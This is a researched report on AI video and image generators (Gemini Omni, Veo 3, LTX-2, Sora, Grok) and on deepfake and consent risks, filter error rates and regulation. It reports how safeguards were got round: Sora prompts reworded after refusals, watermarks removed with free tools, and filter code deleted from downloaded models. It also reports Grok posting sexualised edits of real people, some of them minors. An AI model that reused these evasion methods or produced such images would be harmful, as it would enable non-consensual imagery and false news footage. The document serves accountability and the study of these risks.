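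Google has published even less about the design of Gemini Omni, the model it introduced a year later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the architecture in one sentence, as a transformer with native support for text, vision, video and audio inputs. That description does not show whether Omni generates video by diffusion. The card also lists the kinds of safety tests Google ran but gives no results, so readers cannot compare Omni's failure rates with those OpenAI publishes for its image generator.

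### Veo 3's deepfakes, as Google judged them and as viewers met them

Google described its findings on Veo 3's deepfakes but gave no numbers. When testers started from an image, the model could make "quite good deep-fakes". Google judged them worse than those from dedicated deepfake tools and much harder to control, especially what the people in them said. It also found that Veo 3 rendered text badly, made small errors that exposed its videos as fake, and favoured cinematic footage with dramatic angles and frequent cuts. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) adds that Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, could partly reduce the risk.

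Veo 3 is best compared with a dedicated face-swapping tool when a forger wants to put words in a particular politician's mouth. That comparison is less relevant to false news footage, which shows an event and can feature strangers. TIME tested this use in June 2025, two weeks after the launch, for *Google's New AI Tool Generates Convincing Deepfakes of Riots, Conflict, and Election Fraud*. Its journalists used Veo 3 to make videos of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, Chinese researchers handling a bat in a laboratory, an election worker shredding ballots, and Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza. The clips contained visible mistakes, but experts told TIME that they could still inflame people if someone posted them with a misleading caption during a crisis.

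Google responded that all Veo 3 videos carried SynthID and that it was also adding a visible watermark. TIME had shown what the tool would make, but not that such clips were deceiving people. Evidence of deception came within weeks, from a far more trivial eight-second clip. It showed a television reporter in a yellow raincoat, supposedly in Mexico City, as a motorcyclist fell into a flooded pothole behind her. The Veo logo was in the bottom right corner throughout, but many viewers took the clip for real news, according to *False* (2025), a fact-check by Annie Lab, a project at the University of Hong Kong.

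The weaknesses Google listed in 2025 are less reassuring now. Omni still cuts between several shots by default, but Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, tells users to ask for "a single continuous shot" if they want one. In the guide, Google also promises correct, readable text, although the May 2026 model card still called perfectly accurate text a challenge. Users can also time events to the second and specify the dialogue.

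### Editing real footage by conversation

Google's guide recommends short instructions for editing footage a user has already filmed, such as making a phone invisible and keeping everything else the same. Its other examples include changing the light and rewriting a sign. Each new instruction applies to the result of the previous edit.

Most of these edits are harmless, but changing a sign can make a real street scene appear to be in another town or put a new slogan on a protester's placard. The crowd, weather and camera movement would still be real. Someone checking the clip might recognise the location and wrongly conclude that the whole video was genuine.

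Omni can also continue a clip beyond its real ending. It uses up to the last ten seconds as context and alters some of the final original frames to hide the join, so the invented material begins before the point where the recording stopped. As of late October 2026, Google did not let developers' users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom edit or extend uploaded videos, though they could edit or extend videos the model had generated.

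### Avatars made from the user's own face and voice

Omni launched with a feature that puts a digital copy of the user into generated scenes. According to VO3 AI, an unofficial and weak source, the user enrols by recording a sequence of numbers. The version in Google's video editor needs one selfie and a short voice recording (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*). Google restricts these avatars to the account holder's likeness.

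This is a form of likeness consent, a product rule that a person's face or voice may be used only after that person has enrolled and agreed. OpenAI's Sora app also had a consent feature. Having people read numbers aloud to enrol makes sense if the app chooses a new sequence each time, because a forger is unlikely to find a recording of the victim reading that sequence. A good voice clone could read it too, so the numbers alone would not stop a well-prepared impostor.

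The rule also covers only the avatar feature. Developers can give Omni reference pictures of a person, or clips of up to three seconds, and ask for that person in a new scene. Google's guide rules out "certain recognizable people" and, in the European countries already mentioned, images of minors. Its list of limitations doesn't mention any requirement that an adult in a reference picture be enrolled. A celebrity may therefore have more protection than a private person whose photograph is on a company website.

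According to the October guide, Omni ignored the sound in a reference clip and developers could not upload separate audio references, which gave voices some protection. The consumer app was apparently more permissive, since PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video* reported that Omni accepted voice references at launch.

### Whether users can change what someone said

Omni can change what a person says in an existing video, but Google withheld this ability at launch. In the May model card, Google DeepMind wrote that it was restricting speech changes "for now" while it studied how to offer them safely. The caution makes sense, because altered speech is especially hard for a viewer to doubt when the face, the room and the occasion are all real.

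The restriction still applied to developers in late October 2026. The guide to version 1.1 stated that Omni did not support voice editing. Users also could not extend an uploaded video with more dialogue if someone was talking in it.

Google released Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, describes more natural speech and better lip movements. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, a longer account from the Chinese site DoNews, lists edits to products, backgrounds, lighting and weather. Neither mentions changing speech in existing footage, which would have been a notable addition. The restriction on such changes probably still applies, but it was last explicitly confirmed for version 1.1. Google has redirected requests for version 1.1 to 1.2 since 3 December.

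Even at its strictest, the restriction allowed invented people to speak. A user could generate a news presenter, write the script and keep extending the clip with new lines.

### What a minute of talking video costs

Version 1.2 makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds, while the previous version had a limit of 10. 杨 also reports controls for several speakers, which Google intends for scenes with dialogue. If these controls work reliably, they address the fault that HaCohen and colleagues found in their own model. However, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), no independent test was available to confirm Google's description.

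At 720p, Google charges developers about $0.07 per second:

one clip: 15 × $0.07 = $1.05

one minute: 4 × $1.05 = $4.20

Google bills by the token. A second of 720p video uses 5,792 tokens, which cost $0.0695 at $12 per million, so the unrounded totals are $1.04 and $4.17. The price differs considerably at other resolutions.

| Resolution | Per second | 15-second clip | Minute from four clips |
|---|---|---|---|
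| 360p | $0.023 | $0.35 | $1.38 |
| 720p | $0.07 | $1.05 | $4.20 |
| 1080p, upscaled | $0.104 | $1.56 | $6.24 |
| 4K, upscaled | $0.209 | $3.14 | $12.54 |

Google Cloud had earlier advertised Omni Flash at $0.10 per second, or $6 a minute. Segmind's *Gemini Omni Flash Video Generation Guide* describes a test at about that price, which generated a ten-second scene of two detectives in a parked car in the rain, each speaking a line. The scene cost $1.02 and took 27 seconds to generate.

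These costs assume that every clip succeeds on the first attempt. If only one in three is usable, a minute of usable video costs $12.60 on average at 720p. Users can reduce that by drafting at 360p, correcting the draft through conversation and paying for higher resolution only at the end, as 杨 describes.

Users can extend a clip in stages to a maximum of 30 seconds, so a longer video needs at least one cut. This is a small obstacle for a fake news report, since real reports often cut between the presenter and the scene. Users can also provide up to six reference images to help keep the presenter's face the same across clips.

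Oberoi reports that Google Vids offers some users 15-second clips at no additional cost, while the Gemini app initially requires a subscription to Google AI Ultra. Prices this low are unlikely to deter anyone who wants to make a single false clip, but they matter more to someone who wants thousands of different ones.

### Seedance and the models anyone can download

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has taken a similar technical approach. Its December 2025 technical report on Seedance 1.5 Pro describes a diffusion transformer with one branch for picture, another for sound, and a module that connects them. Seedance 2.0 followed in February 2026 and accepts text, pictures, video and sound as inputs. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon spread widely, Hollywood studios protested, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The same month, TechNode reported that the company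 had suspended a feature that could produce a person's voice from a photograph of their face.

ByteDance could suspend that feature because Seedance 2.0 ran on its own service. LTX-2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's screening or marking. Character.AI's Ovi is another open-weight model that makes video with sound. It joins a video stream and an audio stream of 5 billion parameters each, whereas LTX-2 uses most of its parameters for video. Both were still in use in August 2026, when *Efficient Audio-Visual Generation via Synchrony-Aware Cross-Modal Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a way to speed up Ovi and the newer LTX-2.3.

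It is hard to tell how close these models come to Google's. HaCohen and colleagues report that people rated LTX-2 clearly above Ovi and about level with Veo 3 and Sora 2. But LTX-2 is their own product, they published neither the scores nor the number of participants, and the comparison predates Omni. By their figures, LTX-2 can make 20 seconds of video with sound in one go, more than Omni 1.2 Flash can. They also report that one denoising step for 121 frames at 720p took 1.22 seconds on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Thirty such steps would take about 37 seconds, not counting the extra predictions for guidance and the final decoding.

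### Why safeguards stay behind when the weights leave

Google checks Omni's prompts and finished videos on its own servers. It decides whether to return each video and adds a watermark before sending it to the user. Google can also tighten the rules quickly or close a user's account.

Someone who has downloaded a model runs all of these stages themselves, so the prompt never reaches the developer. If the package includes a filter or a watermarking program, the user can delete the code that calls it, and the model will still make the same video. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot recall the copies people already have.

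A few protections remain when a developer releases a model's weights. For example, if the developer leaves sexual material out of the training data, the model will be worse at producing it. Users can weaken this protection by training the model further on their own material, and they can teach it a particular face the same way. Licence terms may forbid deception, but the developer can enforce them only after finding the person who broke them. HaCohen and colleagues write that responsible use of LTX-2 requires clear disclosure that a video is synthetic, which leaves the disclosure to the user. They list better traceability as future work.

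Running a large video model still takes suitable hardware and some technical skill, so Google's checks matter for the many people who will only use an app, though they matter less against a determined forger. Because LTX-2 keeps its sound and video latents separate, it can generate a video to fit a recording the user supplies, including one of a cloned voice. The video could show a real person appearing to say something they never said, although this differs from editing genuine footage, the capability Google withheld from Omni.

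## OpenAI's Sora: a social app for generated video, September 2025 to 2026

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model that generates speech and sound along with the picture, and an iPhone app called Sora, which lasted less than seven months. The app was a social network where people made short clips of themselves and their friends. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, so it could decide whose faces the model was allowed to show, and it built the app around that control.

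The Sora app was at first open only by invitation, in the United States and Canada. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), a study of Sora 2's output, describes a vertical feed of ten-second clips with likes, comments and a tool for remixing other people's videos. Within 72 hours the app had more than 164,000 downloads and had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. It reached a million downloads in five days.

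### How a cameo worked

The app's main attraction was the "cameo", a reusable copy of a person's face and voice. To create one, a user made a single short video and audio recording in the app, which verified their identity and captured their likeness for the model, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). VentureBeat reported that presenters at the launch said enrolment included challenges to prevent impersonation.

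The user then chose who else could use the cameo. Anyone with permission could type a prompt to put the user in a new scene without asking again. The user could see every video containing the cameo, including unposted drafts, and could delete any of them or withdraw permission. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

Users could choose who used their likeness, but at first they could not control what those people did with it. 9to5Mac pointed out that a friend could make someone's cameo express political views that the person detested. Bill Peebles, who led Sora, soon announced that users could write restrictions in ordinary language, such as a ban on political commentary or on a particular word. This was an improvement, although users had to anticipate the abuse. Deleting a clip afterwards removed it from Sora but not from the phone of someone who had downloaded it. Google's later avatars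 in Gemini Omni avoid misuse by friends because only the account holder can use them.

### People who had not enrolled

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company blocked text requests for videos of public figures and any video of a real person who had not consented through a cameo. It also restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people and did not accept video uploads.

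The upload restrictions were probably the main protection for private people, since a model cannot reproduce someone's face without images of that person. Famous people were harder to protect because the model could already generate some of their likenesses from a text prompt alone. OpenAI's software therefore had to recognise either the request or the resulting face.

In a small NewsGuard experiment on 10 October 2025, Sora refused prompts that named Volodymyr Zelensky, but one that referred only to Ukraine's wartime leader produced a man who resembled him, in military-style clothes outside a large villa. The same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. Similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may have fixed the gap within days, but so few attempts cannot rule out that other wordings still worked.

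#### Bryan Cranston

The actor Bryan Cranston had not enrolled either, but users generated his face and voice during the first weeks. Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October, Cranston, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It had required people to opt in from the start but failed to enforce that rule in Cranston's case.

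Cranston thanked OpenAI for the improvement, but it depended on his being famous and having a union and agents. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told NPR (2025) that rightsholders could not feasibly find every use of their material. A private person would have had even less chance of finding a clip posted by a stranger.

#### Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities

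OpenAI's protection for public figures did not cover "historical figures", according to a Digital Music News report cited in *Dream machine* (2026). Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. The families of Robin Williams and George Carlin were among those who objected.

OpenAI let Sora users make videos of dead people, who cannot record a cameo to opt in. An opt-in rule without exceptions would have excluded all of them, even Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson. OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from estates and the actors' union, AP (2026) reported. The company stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and let estates opt out on behalf of the people they represented.

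Sora's users therefore could not depict living people who had not enrolled, but they could depict a dead person until a representative objected. Relying on objections works tolerably for King, whose estate is active and well advised. It does little to protect someone whose relatives have never heard of the app, and offensive clips may circulate before anyone can object.

#### Photographs of friends and family

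OpenAI also relaxed its rule on uploads. In March 2026 it described a system that let users animate photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had agreed, SecurityBrief UK reported. These videos faced stricter moderation than those made with characters, with tighter limits for children, and always carried a visible mark when shared.

Until then, OpenAI had relied on a recording by the person depicted to establish consent. For photographs, it accepted the uploader's word that the person had consented. Most people who animate a relative's photograph are presumably honest, but this check is weakest against someone who intends to abuse the photograph and is willing to lie.

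### What OpenAI's filters caught

Sora screened content before and after generation, much like ChatGPT's image generator. The checks on a finished video covered its frames, a description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. A transcript records the words but not who is speaking, so checking transcripts alone could not have caught an imitation of Cranston's voice.

OpenAI tested the system with thousands of prompts its testers had designed to elicit unsafe videos. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety restraints, and graded the videos. It then measured how often the production filters missed unsafe videos and how often they blocked harmless ones.

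| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks policy | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Nudity and sexual content, no real likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |
| Nudity and sexual content, real likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |

The filters missed about 1 in 22 unsafe political videos and 1 in 63 sexual videos of real people. These figures cover only the check on finished videos. The complete system probably missed fewer, because the prompt check would have stopped some requests earlier.

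OpenAI's later cards for its image models have no equivalent of the figures for harmless videos. These figures matter because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. Suppose that one political video in a hundred broke the rules. Among 10,000 such videos, the filters would block:

violations: 100 × (100% − 4.48%) ≈ 96

harmless videos: 9,900 × 1.33% ≈ 132

Even though both error rates look low, more than half of the blocked videos would be harmless if the test rates hold in everyday use. If OpenAI chose harmless test prompts that looked suspicious, Sora would block fewer harmless videos in practice.

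A more serious limitation is that none of the six categories covers a false news report, or a non-sexual video of a real person who has not consented. OpenAI therefore published no success rate for clips like those of King and Cranston. It acknowledged that some deception depends on context and is hard for classifiers to detect, and relied on provenance to reduce that risk.

### Sixteen false claims out of twenty

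Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the app on false claims for NewsGuard two weeks after its launch. They took the 20 most recent claims from NewsGuard's database of provable falsehoods, all of which had spread between 24 September and 10 October. They left out six claims about named public officials because Sora's rules already excluded such people. Two analysts entered each claim as a plain statement. After a refusal, they tried up to two other wordings, for example by asking for a news report or replacing "ICE agent" with "immigration official".

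Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 false claims, 11 on the first attempt and five after rewording. Most showed an apparent newsreader delivering the claim, and others showed the supposed event. One showed a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company was withdrawing its sponsorship of the Super Bowl because of the halftime performer, although Coca-Cola wasn't a sponsor. Another showed immigration officers detaining a toddler, and looked more realistic than the blurry picture that had originally accompanied the claim.

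Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora produced videos supporting all five. Three of the claims alleged fraud in Moldova's September election, including officials tearing up ballots. Each Moldovan video took less than five minutes to make.

Sora refused the other four claims. Two were medical falsehoods about Tylenol and COVID-19 vaccines, one blamed Israel for an attack on a British synagogue, and one described the National Guard pepper-spraying left-leaning protesters. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not explain why Sora rejected these and accepted the rest.

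The 80% figure is imprecise because the test used only 20 claims. They were the latest in one company's database rather than a random sample of such falsehoods, and even a random sample with the same result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The test also did not measure how often ordinary users tried to make false news. Still, a filter that reliably recognised fabricated news would not have allowed 16 of the 20 claims.

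OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibited misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acted when it detected misuse. OpenAI therefore relied partly on reports and enforcement after a false news video had been made. This approach is sensible for a clip whose meaning depends on its caption, but it works less well once the clip has moved to a platform that OpenAI doesn't control.

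### Clips that left the app

Each downloaded video carried a visible "Sora" mark that moved around the picture, along with Content Credentials metadata. OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to its service. According to Creative Bloq, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged within about a week of the launch that people were already finding ways to remove the mark. Rubinson and Chomnalez confirmed that free tools could remove it, leaving slight blurring that a casual viewer might miss. Clips without the mark then circulated on other platforms, which often did not show viewers the metadata either.

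Some Sora videos appeared to mislead people even with the watermark visible. NewsGuard identified three such videos that people cited as proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed antifa protesters in early October. The videos collected millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users appeared to believe them, though the number actually deceived is unknown. Chatbots were of little use for checking whether a video was real. In a later NewsGuard test reported by The Decoder, even OpenAI's own ChatGPT failed to identify most of the Sora clips it was given.

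### The closure and its causes

Interest in the app faded quickly. New downloads fell 32% from November to December, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). By January they had fallen 45%, according to TechCrunch, cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app and the API, which developers used to access the model. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and the API on 24 September.

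The announcement also ended an agreement with Disney that was barely three months old. Disney had planned to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it needed to focus and demand for computing power was growing. Its Sora researchers would continue to work on simulating the physical world, with robotics as the goal. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that. If the loss and the lower figure describe the same period, OpenAI was losing more than $2 a day on each daily user, or over $60 a month, when a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month. OpenAI had reportedly moved Sora's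 computing capacity to a new model for coding and business customers before it announced the closure.

Much of the coverage emphasized deepfakes. AP's headline called Sora the app "that sparked deepfake concerns", though its article did not claim that those concerns caused the closure. Some accounts did, including the OECD's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora App After Deepfake Harms and Backlash* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, whose summary attributes the closure to the backlash. But an entry for one of the news articles listed beneath that summary describes the closure as a business decision about cost and strategy.

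The business explanation has better support. OpenAI kept the API open for another six months, which would have been odd if it had mainly wanted to stop deepfakes. It also dropped plans to put video generation into ChatGPT, where it could have started again without a social feed. Only the day before the announcement, it had published a post in which it still presented Sora's safeguards as an improving system.

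The disputes may have contributed indirectly. Stricter rules on celebrities and film characters probably made the app less entertaining for some users, and handling complaints took staff and money. But the download figures don't distinguish those effects from the novelty wearing off.

### Redress, and what remained

Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* that Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because people had been harmed. Gregory argued that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure if a video was real, whether it showed a joke or a war, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

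While the app was running, people could report a video, and OpenAI could remove it or penalise the account. Enrolled users could delete videos of themselves directly. Removing a video stopped further viewing on Sora, but neither removal nor the app's closure deleted copies on other platforms or repaired the damage to someone's reputation.

The discontinuation ended new cameos and the feed, and later ended developers' access to the model. OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. Deletion protects the people who recorded their faces and voices, but it could also make old clips harder to trace if OpenAI's search tools depend on stored copies of the videos. Clips that people had already downloaded or reposted stayed where they were.

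OpenAI also kept the model. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up founded by Peebles, film executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The start-up would adapt Sora for filmmakers, and OpenAI would receive shares in the company. The two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would get the model's weights. With the weights, the start-up could run Sora on its own servers and set its own rules about whose face may appear.

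## Grok and sexualised images of real people, winter 2025 to 2026

OpenAI tried, with some failures, to keep living people out of Sora's videos until they had consented. Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's social network X, edited photographs of real people without requiring their consent. At the end of December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in pictures posted on X, and Grok published the results there. Musk's company xAI, which made Grok and owned X at the time, has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of the rocket company SpaceX.

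### One reply was enough

Grok has a public account on X. A user who saw a stranger's photograph could reply to it, tag the account and describe a change in a few words. The model edited the photograph, and the account posted the new version publicly before the person in the picture had any chance to object.

Accounts differ on when the surge began. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit any image on X with one click. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) dates it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The article reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in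 the nine days after.

The new button probably started the surge, and Musk's post probably enlarged it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total for the period from 29 December is about 4.6 million images. If the two datasets are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, then nearly 500,000 a day from New Year's Eve.

### Why it spread faster than earlier tools

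Software that undresses people in photographs is older than Grok. Someone using a separate program has to find it, save a photograph of the victim, upload it and post the result where others will see it. X already had the photographs and the audience, so a user needed only a single reply. Imran Ahmed, chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

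The public replies probably also attracted new users, because each one showed a successful request alongside the resulting picture. Grok generated and published a picture in a single step, whereas ChatGPT screens a picture and then shows it only to the person who asked, who must decide whether to post it. Some of the people Grok depicted were well-known performers or influencers, but others were ordinary users. On 5 January, one woman replied that she had not given permission for a picture of her and told Grok to delete it.

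Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced more than 43,000 images in under four hours. Videos take more work to make than pictures, and many of Grok's pictures were less explicit, so the comparison reflects speed better than harm.

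### Three million images, and how sure that is

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool looked for photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It flagged 12,995 images, and the researchers extrapolated from that share:

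(12,995 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, chance adds an error of only about 30,000 images either way. The classifier's mistakes matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flags):

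F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

true number = flagged number × precision ÷ recall

An F1 score of 95% is compatible with a true total anywhere from 2.7 million to 3.3 million. If precision and recall are equal, the false alarms and the misses cancel out and the total stays at 3.0 million. A tool with perfect recall and a precision of 90.5% also scores 95%, but the true total is then 2.7 million. With the two values swapped, it is 3.3 million.

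The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. Researchers confirmed by eye that the person in each was clearly under 18, which probably excluded some older teenagers. Extrapolating from these images gives a total of 23,338, with a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000 that reflects only sampling error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the finding because 23,338 is a central estimate, not a minimum. The category also includes images of children in swimwear, not all of which would meet a legal definition of abuse material.

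The researchers also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so the three million may include images of invented people, images that users requested of themselves, and edits of photographs that were already revealing. The figure is an estimate of sexualised images, and the number made without consent is unknown.

Three other counts help to check it. Bouchaud analysed an earlier sample for the non-profit AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed* (2025). The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for a day, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

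| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts by Grok | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
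| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65%, or 3.0 million, were sexualised images of anyone |

The Times counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative, which explains at least part of the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million. Its agreement on the order of magnitude is useful corroboration because the Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns against X and was sued by Musk in 2023. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The counts cover only what Grok's account posted publicly on X, so they exclude pictures that people made privately in the Grok app or on its website.

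### What xAI restricted, and what still worked

- Early January 2026: X promised to report harmful outputs to the police and permanently suspend accounts that made illegal images, according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*.
- 8 January: X limited image making through Grok's account to paying users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate gives the date as 9 January.
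- 14 January: X said it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X also promised to block images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where they are illegal.
- June 2026: xAI removed links to explicit deepfakes on its own site after WIRED reported them.

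The payment rule considerably reduced the number of images, according to the Times, but paying users could still generate them. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, later argued that the rule "simply made that generation profitable", as quoted in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X says it will sort of crack down* notes that the rules of 14 January treated the public account and the Grok tab on X differently. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the ban on edits was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

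Reuters reported that in later tests Grok still produced sexualised pictures when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This finding is damaging because software usually struggles to infer a lack of consent, but here the users had stated it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. xAI took down the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

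Two accounts from September agree that abuse material remained on X but disagree on whether Grok was still a source of it. Both cover investigations by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, writes that Grok was still generating banned content. PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, written in Hungarian, reports that X had reined in Grok but still could not control what its users posted.

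All these tests show that people could get round the restrictions. None of them repeated the January counts, so nobody has published a comparable figure for how many images Grok made after the rules changed.

### Regulators and attorneys general

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations, but the British and EU regulators had not reached decisions by early December 2026.

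#### Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, took proportionate steps to keep users from encountering them, and removed them quickly. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act does not let it investigate how the standalone Grok service makes images.

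The Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. If Grok's account posts an edited photograph on X, other users can encounter it, so X's duties apply. If someone makes the same picture privately in the Grok app, it generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. British law therefore gave Ofcom power over the distribution of the images but almost none over the tool that generated them. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It can examine whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and built in adequate safeguards.

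According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom also announced an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices it controlled. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints about it. It had found that accounts without a verified age could view some pornography on X, but it considered this not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed the fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with a further update due before the end of the year. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding, which must come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

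#### The European Union

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. These duties come from Articles 34 and 35 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is also examining whether X submitted a separate risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

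Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and so belonged in the reports, though X could argue that it is a separate service. Vergnolle's argument is persuasive for the Grok account that posts pictures on X, but harder to make for the standalone app. The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026.

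#### The United States

California's attorney general had opened an investigation into xAI before X announced its restrictions of 14 January. On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their states' consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

Jones argues that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote Grok and then misled the public about the changes they made in January. The Virginia complaint cites Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions that guide the model), which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. No court has yet tested these claims. Clubic reports that before its stock market listing, SpaceX warned investors of legal risks connected with Grok, which it put at more than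 €460 million.

### xAI's defence

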